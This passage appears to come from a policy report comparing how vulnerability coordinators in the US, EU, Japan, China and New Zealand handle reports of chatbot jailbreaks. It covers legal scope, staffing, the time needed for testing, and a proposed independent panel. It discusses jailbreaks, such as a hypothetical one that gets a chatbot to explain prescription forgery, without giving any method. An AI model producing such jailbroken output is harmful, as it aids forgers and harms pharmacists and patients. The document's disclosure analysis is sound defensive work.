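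IPA also sorts published flaws by their CVSS score and puts any flaw without a score in the "low" group. Of the 44 it published in the second quarter of 2026, four were low, 13 medium, 23 high and four critical. CERT/CC's jailbreak notes have no score, so under this rule they would count as low severity, regardless of what the jailbreaks could make a chatbot explain.

### Europe's coordinators and the reporting duty

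The European Union has gone furthest in requiring coordinators by law. Article 12 of NIS2, its main cybersecurity directive, requires each member state to name one of its CSIRTs as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator acts as a trusted intermediary that identifies and contacts the companies concerned, helps people who report flaws, and negotiates timetables when a flaw affects several parties. CERT/CC does the same work, but no statute gives it that role.

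NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness in information and communication products or services that a "cyber threat" can exploit. An online chatbot is a service even if nobody regards its model as a product. It is less clear whether a jailbreak involves a cyber threat, which EU law defines as something that could harm "network and information systems, the users of such systems and other persons". On a broad reading, a jailbreak for forging prescriptions could qualify because the pharmacist who accepts the forgery is one of the "other persons". A stricter reading requires the threat to harm a computer system first. The directive does not settle this, so a CSIRT that wanted to decline jailbreaks could rely on the stricter reading.

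Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, includes adversarial examples among the "AI specific vulnerabilities" that developers must address where appropriate. The Act thus uses "vulnerabilities" for the kind of flaw in VU#425163 that several CERT/CC analysts preferred to call a weakness. But Article 15 regulates the makers of high-risk systems and gives CSIRTs no role in receiving reports about them.

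A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours to the coordinating CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. European CSIRTs therefore receive some reports because vendors must send them, whereas CERT/CC has to ask vendors for a response and often gets none.

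### Whether a model is a product

The duty applies to a model flaw only if the model is a product or part of one. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises the European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, under which software is a product if the user obtains it and runs it on a system on the user's side, but not if it runs remotely and the user merely accesses it. Sorena's *Scope and products with digital elements* adds that the legal definition of a product includes its "remote data processing solutions", and that components a company places on the market separately can also be products.

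Suppose a company offers the same model in a browser, in a phone app and as downloadable weights, and the prescription jailbreak works on all three.

| How people get the model | Is it a product under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Through a web page | Probably not, because the software runs remotely and the user only accesses it |
| Through a phone app | The app is a product, and the remote model is arguably part of it, because the app can't answer without it |
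| As a file of weights | Arguable, because the user runs it locally but the Act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers |

The answer in the second row depends on who runs the model. The Act counts remote processing that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for, so an app maker that buys answers from another company's model would have a weaker link to that model. The third row is also complicated because the Act generally excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral all publish weights, and whether each does so commercially would need separate analysis.

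A jailbreak also may not count as exploitation under the Act, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the system owner's permission. A forger who types a jailbreak into an ordinary account has permission to use the chatbot, but not to use it for forgery. The developer's lawyers could argue either way, and would have an incentive to conclude that the 24-hour reporting period hadn't started.

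The Commission's guidance is its official interpretation but is not binding, according to Noerr's *EU Commission sets out details of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning. The Commission may also issue guidance on how the Act interacts with the AI Act, which would be the natural place to answer the question about models.

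### A Dutch example

The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC-NL, is one of the better-known European teams and helped write the July 2026 guide. On its *Report vulnerability* page, NCSC-NL invites people to report weaknesses on its own website. Other Dutch public bodies also rely on NCSC-NL. Ctgb, the authority that approves pesticides, directs finders to NCSC-NL in the same words on its own *Report vulnerability* page and promises to discuss and resolve the problem with the centre.

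If Ctgb added a chatbot to its site to answer farmers' questions, and a visitor found that it would reveal confidential test data from a manufacturer's application, the published instructions would apply because the weakness is on the website and its owner is known. If the same visitor found that a commercial chatbot explained how to forge a prescription, neither page would apply. NIS2 would support asking the national coordinator for help, particularly if several companies were involved. Neither page mentions AI, but that omission is not a decision to accept or refuse jailbreak reports.

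### China's databases

Several state bodies in China collect vulnerabilities, and vendors must report to one of them, the industry ministry. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, a company that provides a network product must send details of a vulnerability to the ministry's database within two days. The report includes the product's name, model and version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do. The database passes the information on to CNCERT, the national response team, and to a national notification centre for network security.

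The duty is broader than the European one because it applies even when no attack has taken place. The same provisions forbid giving unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. A Chinese researcher who found a jailbreak that works on Chinese and American chatbots could probably report it to each developer, but would take a legal risk by sending it to CERT/CC. FLARE-AI, which sends a single report to many recipients, would raise the same problem.

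According to the South China Morning Post, one of the four reporting sites the ministry launched accepts reports of flaws in computers, telecommunications equipment, AI and blockchain products, with state-backed institutions as operators. A more specialised database for AI flaws followed on 12 December 2025. A news item on the brokerage site Webull says the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) created it under the ministry's guidance. CAICT is to collect and verify vulnerabilities in AI products and press their makers to act.

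China has a second national database for AI flaws, attached to the China National Vulnerability Database (CNNVD). At a conference on 22 September 2026, its operators named the first companies to support it, including the security firms Venustech (Sina, *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位*, 2026) and 360. Sina Finance's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026) says 360 was chosen for finding AI vulnerabilities, giving early warning of them and reporting them. These companies are a different source of reports from the independent finders on whom CERT/CC relies. Large security firms have staff who can test models, and official recognition gives them a reason to keep sending results.

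*China National Vulnerability Database* reports that a centre belonging to the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, runs CNNVD. Vendors abroad may therefore hesitate to share unfixed flaws with it. Britain's NCSC also belongs to an intelligence agency, but British law does not require vendors to report every flaw within two days.

### The crowd test and what it counted

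In an officially backed crowd test in China in 2025, outside testers attacked large language models and reportedly found 281 vulnerabilities. Of these, 177 (63%) were specific to such models, and the other 104 were of kinds found in other software.

The proportion is far higher than in CERT/CC's vulnerability notes, where six of the 22 AI-related notes classified earlier concerned prompt injection or model behaviour. But the two figures come from very different processes. Testers asked to attack chatbots will mostly report chatbot flaws, while CERT/CC's notes cover only flaws that finders chose to report, analysts accepted and someone decided to publish. "Specific to large models" is also a broad description that could include both prompt injection and jailbreaks, and the totals don't show how serious each flaw was or how reliably it appeared. The test does show that its organisers were willing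 to count such flaws as vulnerabilities.

China's AI vulnerability databases may not accept every jailbreak. The ministry asks for a product and a version in its rules, and the published descriptions of the two AI databases don't define a model-behaviour flaw. At least some of the activity concerns ordinary software. Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) reports that CNNVD issued a bulletin on 2 April 2026 about a surge of AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March, at a time when officials were worried about flaws in the agent program OpenClaw.

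As well as handling incidents, CNCERT was involved in the second version of China's AI security governance framework, released on 15 September 2025 according to GMT8 Press' *"Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" 2.0 released* (2025). CAICT, which runs the ministry's AI database, published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) a month after the database opened. The report argues that traditional management mechanisms are hard to adapt to AI security, that testing and evaluation have become more difficult, and that defences are still at an exploratory stage.

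### The answers compared

New Zealand's national centre does less with a report than any of these. According to its *How to report a vulnerability*, NCSC New Zealand offers to help finders who want to stay anonymous or have had no reply from a vendor. It passes the information on but does not verify or investigate it.

| Place | Who receives the report | Authority | Are model-behaviour flaws in scope? |
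|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The developer, or a government service for public-sector systems | Voluntary advice and code | Yes in the advice to developers; no national intake for commercial chatbots |
| Japan | IPA, then JPCERT/CC or the website's manager | Ministry notice of 2017 | Not mentioned |
| European Union | The national CSIRT named as coordinator | NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act | Arguable, and dependent on how people get the model |
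| China | The industry ministry's database; CNNVD also collects AI flaws | Binding rules on vendors | Partly; the crowd test counted them |
| New Zealand | The national centre, which forwards reports | None stated | Not mentioned |

New Zealand's approach spares its response team the slow work of reproducing jailbreaks, which falls to the vendor. But no one independent has confirmed a forwarded report. If a jailbreak works only some of the time, a company that tries it a few times and sees nothing has little reason to look further. CERT/CC does more work by reproducing a flaw first, but it can then support the finder if the vendor doubts the report.

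Developers have more reason to classify a jailbreak as something other than a vulnerability where reporting laws are strongest. A vendor that calls a jailbreak a vulnerability when CERT/CC asks about it risks little beyond embarrassment. In China, the same admission could start a two-day reporting deadline, and in the EU a 24-hour one if attackers are already using the flaw. Clear guidance on how the rules apply to models would give developers less room to avoid the label, and the European Commission has said it may write more guidance.

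The rules also make it harder to keep a flaw secret when it affects products in several countries, as jailbreaks tend to. Suppose the prescription jailbreak works on an American, a French and a Chinese chatbot, and the finder asks CERT/CC to arrange one publication date. If the Chinese company treats the flaw as a product vulnerability, the ministry learns of it within two days and CNCERT soon afterwards. If criminals are already using it and the French company's app counts as a product, the French coordinator and ENISA learn of it too. Each recipient has a legitimate reason to know, but the embargo now includes several governments that the finder didn't choose. Anyone who sees a leaked jailbreak can use it immediately by pasting it into a chatbot, whereas an attacker with a leaked summary of a bug like Tarn's would still have to build a malformed file.

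## Whether response teams have the mandate, skills and staff to judge model flaws

Chinese law can force a vendor to report a flaw, and EU law can do so once attackers are using it. CERT/CC can only use persuasion and publicity. It can take a case, assign a CVE ID and publish a note, but it can't make a developer answer an email, open its logs or retrain a model. These powers are enough for most software bugs, because an analyst can confirm the bug without the vendor's help, and few vendors would dispute that letting strangers run commands on a customer's machine is a flaw. With a jailbreak, someone first has to decide what the chatbot should have refused. Analysts then need the skill and time to test the jailbreak properly, in a year when the number of published software vulnerabilities has more than doubled.

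### Authority over a vendor's own policy

The US government funds CERT/CC's work. The Department of Defense sponsors the SEI, and CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, sponsors the vulnerability notes. AISIRT also works with sponsors in both departments, according to Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, an interview with Gregory Touhill, director of the SEI's CERT Division. Sponsorship gives the analysts no power over vendors. It may influence which cases the analysts spend time on, although CERT/CC published two CISA-sponsored notes on chatbot jailbreaks in 2025.

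The SEI has described AISIRT's remit in two ways. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* gives the scope as "all sorts of AI systems", from commerce and lifestyle platforms to critical infrastructure, with defence and national security among the most important. By 2024, Infosecurity Magazine was reporting that the team focused on systems used by defence and national security organisations. Both can be true if the team accepts any report but gives defence priority, and Touhill did say that it takes reports from government, industry and consumers. A jailbreak for forging prescriptions would then be in scope, but probably low priority. The university also said that the team would support the response capabilities called for in President Biden's executive order on AI, but that part of the mandate lost its basis when President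 Trump rescinded the order.

When a developer's usage rules are public, nearly anyone can judge whether its chatbot's answer breaks them. Suppose the rules forbid help with forgery and the chatbot explains how to forge a prescription. An analyst needs no special authority to compare the two. The developer might reply that the answer was too vague to help a forger, but that is a question of fact that a pharmacist could settle. It might also reply that the rule has nothing to do with security. CERT/CC can decide that point for its own notes because its decision binds nobody else. It did so when it published the Keras flaw over Google's objection.

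CERT/CC has less basis for judging a flaw when outsiders can't see the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic grade reports about weapons-related outputs against confidential criteria, so an analyst could say that an answer looks dangerous but not that it broke the rule. Where no rule exists, CERT/CC would have to supply one, as it did for Keras, where the implicit policy was uncontroversial. But people disagree a great deal about whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock. If a government-sponsored team published its own view of what chatbots may say, critics could reasonably accuse it of regulating speech.

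The US government has stronger powers than its coordinators. Gleave and colleagues write that an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyber attacks led the government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, days after its launch. The threat of such an intervention may make coordination harder, because a developer that could lose a product over a jailbreak has another reason to say little to a coordinator with government sponsors.

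### AISIRT's staff and tools

The SEI set up AISIRT to provide the skills that ordinary response teams lack. Researchers there decided in the summer of 2023 that somebody had to work out how to respond to incidents involving AI. The team was partly operational in August and fully operational by October, probably because it could borrow so much from CERT/CC. Touhill and McIlvenny kept the existing rules of engagement for cyber incidents and took the structure of a conventional CSIRT as their model. AISIRT has four components:

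- an incident response element for AI
- a toolset for discovering AI vulnerabilities
- a framework for managing the vulnerabilities it learns about
- a "situational awareness" service, meaning one that follows current threats

A team lead explains the technical findings to the people affected. The other staff are system and database administrators, network engineers, threat intelligence researchers and machine-learning practitioners, and the team calls on specialists from Carnegie Mellon and outside partners as needed. Only the machine-learning practitioners are there specifically for the models. This mix suits a flaw in SGLang, where the analyst has to understand a server and the program running on it, but it is less suited to deciding whether a chatbot's answer would help a forger. The university described its wider pool as experts in cybersecurity, AI and machine learning, so a specialist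 in another field, such as a pharmacist, would have to come from somewhere else.

McIlvenny and Touhill concluded in 2024 that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. They also said that the complexity of AI systems complicates triage, diagnosis and troubleshooting, and that tools for identifying the vulnerabilities "aren't there yet". McIlvenny estimated that at least 20% of the team's structure would need to change.

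Touhill told Federal News Network that an AI system may run in several companies' clouds, use several programming languages and take in far more data than ordinary business software, which makes it extremely difficult to tell an attack from a defect. Incident responders need to tell them apart to know whether there is an intruder to remove. The distinction matters less to a coordinator, because CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability doesn't require an attacker. Touhill also said that some of the reports described "self-inflicted wounds", where developers rushing to market had skipped some normal software engineering practices. Analysts with a conventional background can handle those reports.

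Touhill's other difficulty is closer to the problem with jailbreaks. He said that because a generative model keeps learning and its data keep changing, "You can never really quite replicate it". This is too strong as a general rule, because a chatbot's weights usually stay fixed between releases, and a developer that has kept the old version and the logs may be able to repeat the test. Outside analysts have to estimate a success rate instead, and neither the list of staff roles nor the published lessons mention that statistical skill.

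Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the team has come since. Touhill said in that interview that all the AI reports were then under embargo. In 2026 Carnegie Mellon University said AISIRT's staff were reviewing reports from FLARE-AI with CERT/CC's analysts, but gave no results. The best public evidence is in CERT/CC's vulnerability notes, which show that its analysts can identify a bug in AI software, find the vendor and give practical advice. The 2025 jailbreak notes are much weaker evidence of skill in measuring a model's behaviour, because they include neither the number of attempts nor a definition of success.

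The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) seems to know which skills it needs. Its job advertisement *AI Security Software Engineer* lists AI red teaming and experimental designs for large research programmes on AI security as part of the CERT Division's work. An analyst with a background in experimental design would know to fix the number of attempts before starting a test. Such people may be hard to hire, since AI developers also want them and can usually pay more than a university.

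### The surge in software vulnerabilities

A skilled team still needs time. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international non-profit, forecasts each year how many CVE records will appear. In February 2026 its median forecast for the year was 59,427, and it put the chance that the total would fall between 30,012 and 117,673 at 90%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The year has gone well past the median:

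| Date in 2026 | CVE records for the year | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| February | 59,427 | FIRST's median forecast |
| May | 65,632 | Revised forecast by a member of FIRST's team |
| Mid-September | More than 67,000 | Records published so far |
| 13 November | 100,222 | Records published so far, by VulnCheck's count |

The May figure comes from *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) and the September figure from *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026). The November count comes from *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), which also cites another, slightly lower count of 97,664 and gives the 2025 total as 48,150. If records keep appearing at the rate of the two months before mid-November, the 2026 total will exceed the top of FIRST's range.

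A widely repeated figure makes FIRST's forecast look worse than it was at mid-year. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that FIRST's update showed CVE volume more than 46% above the original forecast. Gamblin calculated 46.3% by comparing the first four months with a projection of 43,757 for the year, which was well below the published median. The revised forecast was only about 10% above that median.

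AI was not the main cause of the growth at first. Gamblin found that two organisations had driven most of it up to April. GitHub, the code-hosting site, had issued 4,313 CVE IDs, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, largely by giving IDs to security advisories it had already published. VulnCheck had gone from 26 to 837. Flaws found by AI made up less than 1% of the total. The pace then more than doubled, from about 5,100 records a month to around 12,000 between May and mid-November. By then Josh Bressers of VulnCheck estimated that AI-assisted searching drove "a majority of what we're seeing", but only a small part of that can be counted. VulnCheck credits 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find software flaws. The rest of the AI share would have to come from the many researchers and companies that now search code with such tools.

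Gamblin also argues that "Volume is not burden". Of the 7,773 records that GitHub was likely to publish between May and December, Gamblin expected only 0.6% to need immediate action, because attackers were already exploiting the flaw or had more than a 10% chance of doing so soon. This is more reassuring for a hospital deciding what to patch than for a coordinator, whose analysts have to read a report before they know it is minor. But the CVE total overstates coordinators' workload, since many vendors and projects publish records without involving a coordinator.

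### The time left for a jailbreak

Japan's figures are a better guide to what reaches a coordinator. IPA received 63 software reports in the second quarter of 2025 and 182 in the same quarter of 2026. Suppose a team with that intake has three analysts, each with 30 hours a week for casework, or 1,170 hours a quarter in total. Suppose also that an ordinary software report takes six hours from intake to publication.

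Testing a jailbreak carefully takes much longer. Ruling out a 5% success rate requires 59 conversations, which take 5.9 hours at six messages each and a minute per message. If two people each spend two minutes scoring the answer from each conversation, the total is about 9.8 hours for one chatbot. It is about 79 hours for eight chatbots, the number CERT/CC named in its Inception note.

| Software reports in the quarter | Hours per report | Hours left over | Eight-chatbot jailbreaks the team could test |
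|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 6 | 792 | 10 |
| 182 | 6 | 78 | 0 |
| 182 | 4 | 442 | 5 |

The staffing and hours per report are invented, so real teams will differ. An analyst who only wants to confirm that a jailbreak exists can also stop at the first success, which takes five attempts on average if the jailbreak works 20% of the time. Still, the table shows how much other work can reduce the time for model cases. When software reports nearly tripled, the time left for jailbreaks fell by nine-tenths.

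The last row shows what a modest gain in efficiency could do. AI can help achieve that gain, since the government's Gold Eagle programme already uses software to check reports and remove duplicates. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) introduces an article by Melissa Hathaway, who wants sustained investment in automated repair and a coordinated effort among governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations. Automated repair would help with jailbreaks only indirectly, by freeing analysts' time, because a jailbreak has no faulty line of code for a program to rewrite.

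CERT/CC is unlikely to set aside time for jailbreaks under its current rules. It chooses cases partly by severity, and it described the jailbreaks in its Inception note as low severity on their own. An analyst following the rules would therefore handle the SGLang bug before the jailbreaks.

### Money and staff in Washington

The CVE Program, which gives CERT/CC's notes much of their influence, nearly lost its funding in April 2025, when MITRE's contract with the US government to run it was about to lapse. An 11-month extension funded the programme until March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. Without the extension, the existing records would have stayed online but nobody would have added new ones (CPO Magazine, 2025). The programme was still publishing records in November 2026.

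The scare raised the question of who should pay. The US government has always been the programme's only funder, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes that other countries contribute money and staff and share in its governance. In response to suggestions of private stewardship, CISA said that the mandate to lead the programme belongs to the agency and that private entities put shareholder value ahead of national security. That is a fair warning about companies, but it doesn't address the argument for several governments sharing the cost.

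A proposed amendment to the 2027 defence package, reported in June, would make CISA's role in the CVE Program permanent (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could limit the programme's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). This warning is particularly relevant to model flaws because a narrow legal definition of a vulnerability could exclude jailbreaks before the programme had decided what to do with them.

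The Trump administration has slashed CISA's funding, according to CPO Magazine. In October 2026, CISA's vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, was also about to leave after nearly six years at the agency (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). One departure proves little, but CISA took on Gold Eagle and its own reporting platform in the same year. Because CERT/CC depends on CISA's sponsorship, a shortage of money or staff at the agency could affect CERT/CC's analysts in Pittsburgh.

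CISA's plans for the CVE Program don't favour model cases either. Its September 2026 white paper sets out changes to governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records, partly to make records more accurate. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical because CISA had not dealt with the identifiers for software products or released the baseline figures for measuring progress. The programme is struggling to identify ordinary software precisely, so it has little reason to accept records for chatbots whose version nobody outside the company knows.

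### Who else could judge

Response teams could leave the judgement to developers, who have the logs and old versions and can change the model. Gleave and colleagues want companies to give outsiders a quick, safe way to report any jailbreak, and to treat the fix as urgent. They found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. Testing a hundred at 9.8 hours each would take the hypothetical three-person team most of a quarter, so a coordinator could not check them all.

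A developer that handles reports about its own model is the judge in its own case. Gleave and colleagues propose also telling policymakers and users that jailbreaks exist. That works for flaws the company accepts, but if it decides a report is invalid, it may see nothing to disclose. A good reporting channel at one company also does nothing about the same jailbreak at its competitors.

Stronger response teams would solve the problem of competitors, because they already contact many vendors as part of their work. Touhill said that CERT shares information with more than 3,900 companies, a network that a new body would need years to build. Software emergencies could absorb any extra staff, but a sponsor could prevent this by paying for analysts who work only on models. In the example above, one of the three analysts would have 390 hours a quarter for models, enough for nearly five jailbreaks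 across eight chatbots. The other two would have to turn away 52 of the 182 software reports. That might be acceptable if most of those were as minor as Gamblin's analysis suggests, but the sponsor would have to agree to it in advance. More analysts would still not give CERT/CC a better claim to decide what a chatbot should refuse.

Longpre and Appel's proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would cover more than security, so it could take a report about a biased recruitment tool. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd called it "a brilliant idea", but Bugcrowd sells disclosure services and so is not a neutral observer. *Mind the Gap* (2024) makes a related case for an independent third party to monitor the reporting of AI security incidents and advise those affected. It says the job is hard, partly because of the need to protect the intellectual property in models and to get the right organisation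 to take ownership of a flaw.

A new centre might split scarce expertise and leave finders unsure where to report, although FLARE-AI weakens this objection by letting one report go to several places. FLARE-AI also weakens the case for the centre, since Zhu and colleagues have started building the routing without one. A more serious objection is that a voluntary centre would have no more power than CERT/CC. The developers that gave CERT/CC no public statement on the Inception jailbreak could ignore a second coordinator just as easily. The centre could ask developers to sign agreements on response times and access to logs, but the companies most willing to sign would probably be those that already cooperate. If developers also paid for the centre, CISA's warning about conflicts of interest would apply.

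An independent panel would address the question of authority most directly. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell and colleagues, defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design" and proposes that a panel settle disagreements. The panel could bring in a pharmacist or a chemist for a few days a year, which is more realistic than employing one at AISIRT. It would also be better placed than a government-sponsored team to rule on what a chatbot may say.

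If a developer described its intent vaguely, the panel could interpret the description against the developer, as courts often do with whoever drafted an unclear contract. The panel couldn't enforce its decisions, but a developer could promise in its disclosure policy to accept them, and a broken promise would be easy to see. The panel also wouldn't have to hear hundreds of cases, because most reports never lead to a dispute and one ruling could cover many wordings of the same jailbreak.

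This makes a panel a better use of new money than a second coordinator, as long as developers and response teams keep doing the work they can already do. Someone, most likely CERT/CC, would still need to reproduce a jailbreak before the panel could rule on it. The panel would also need funding from someone other than the companies it judges. The US government pays for most of the existing system, but it is the sponsor most likely to provoke the complaint about regulating speech.
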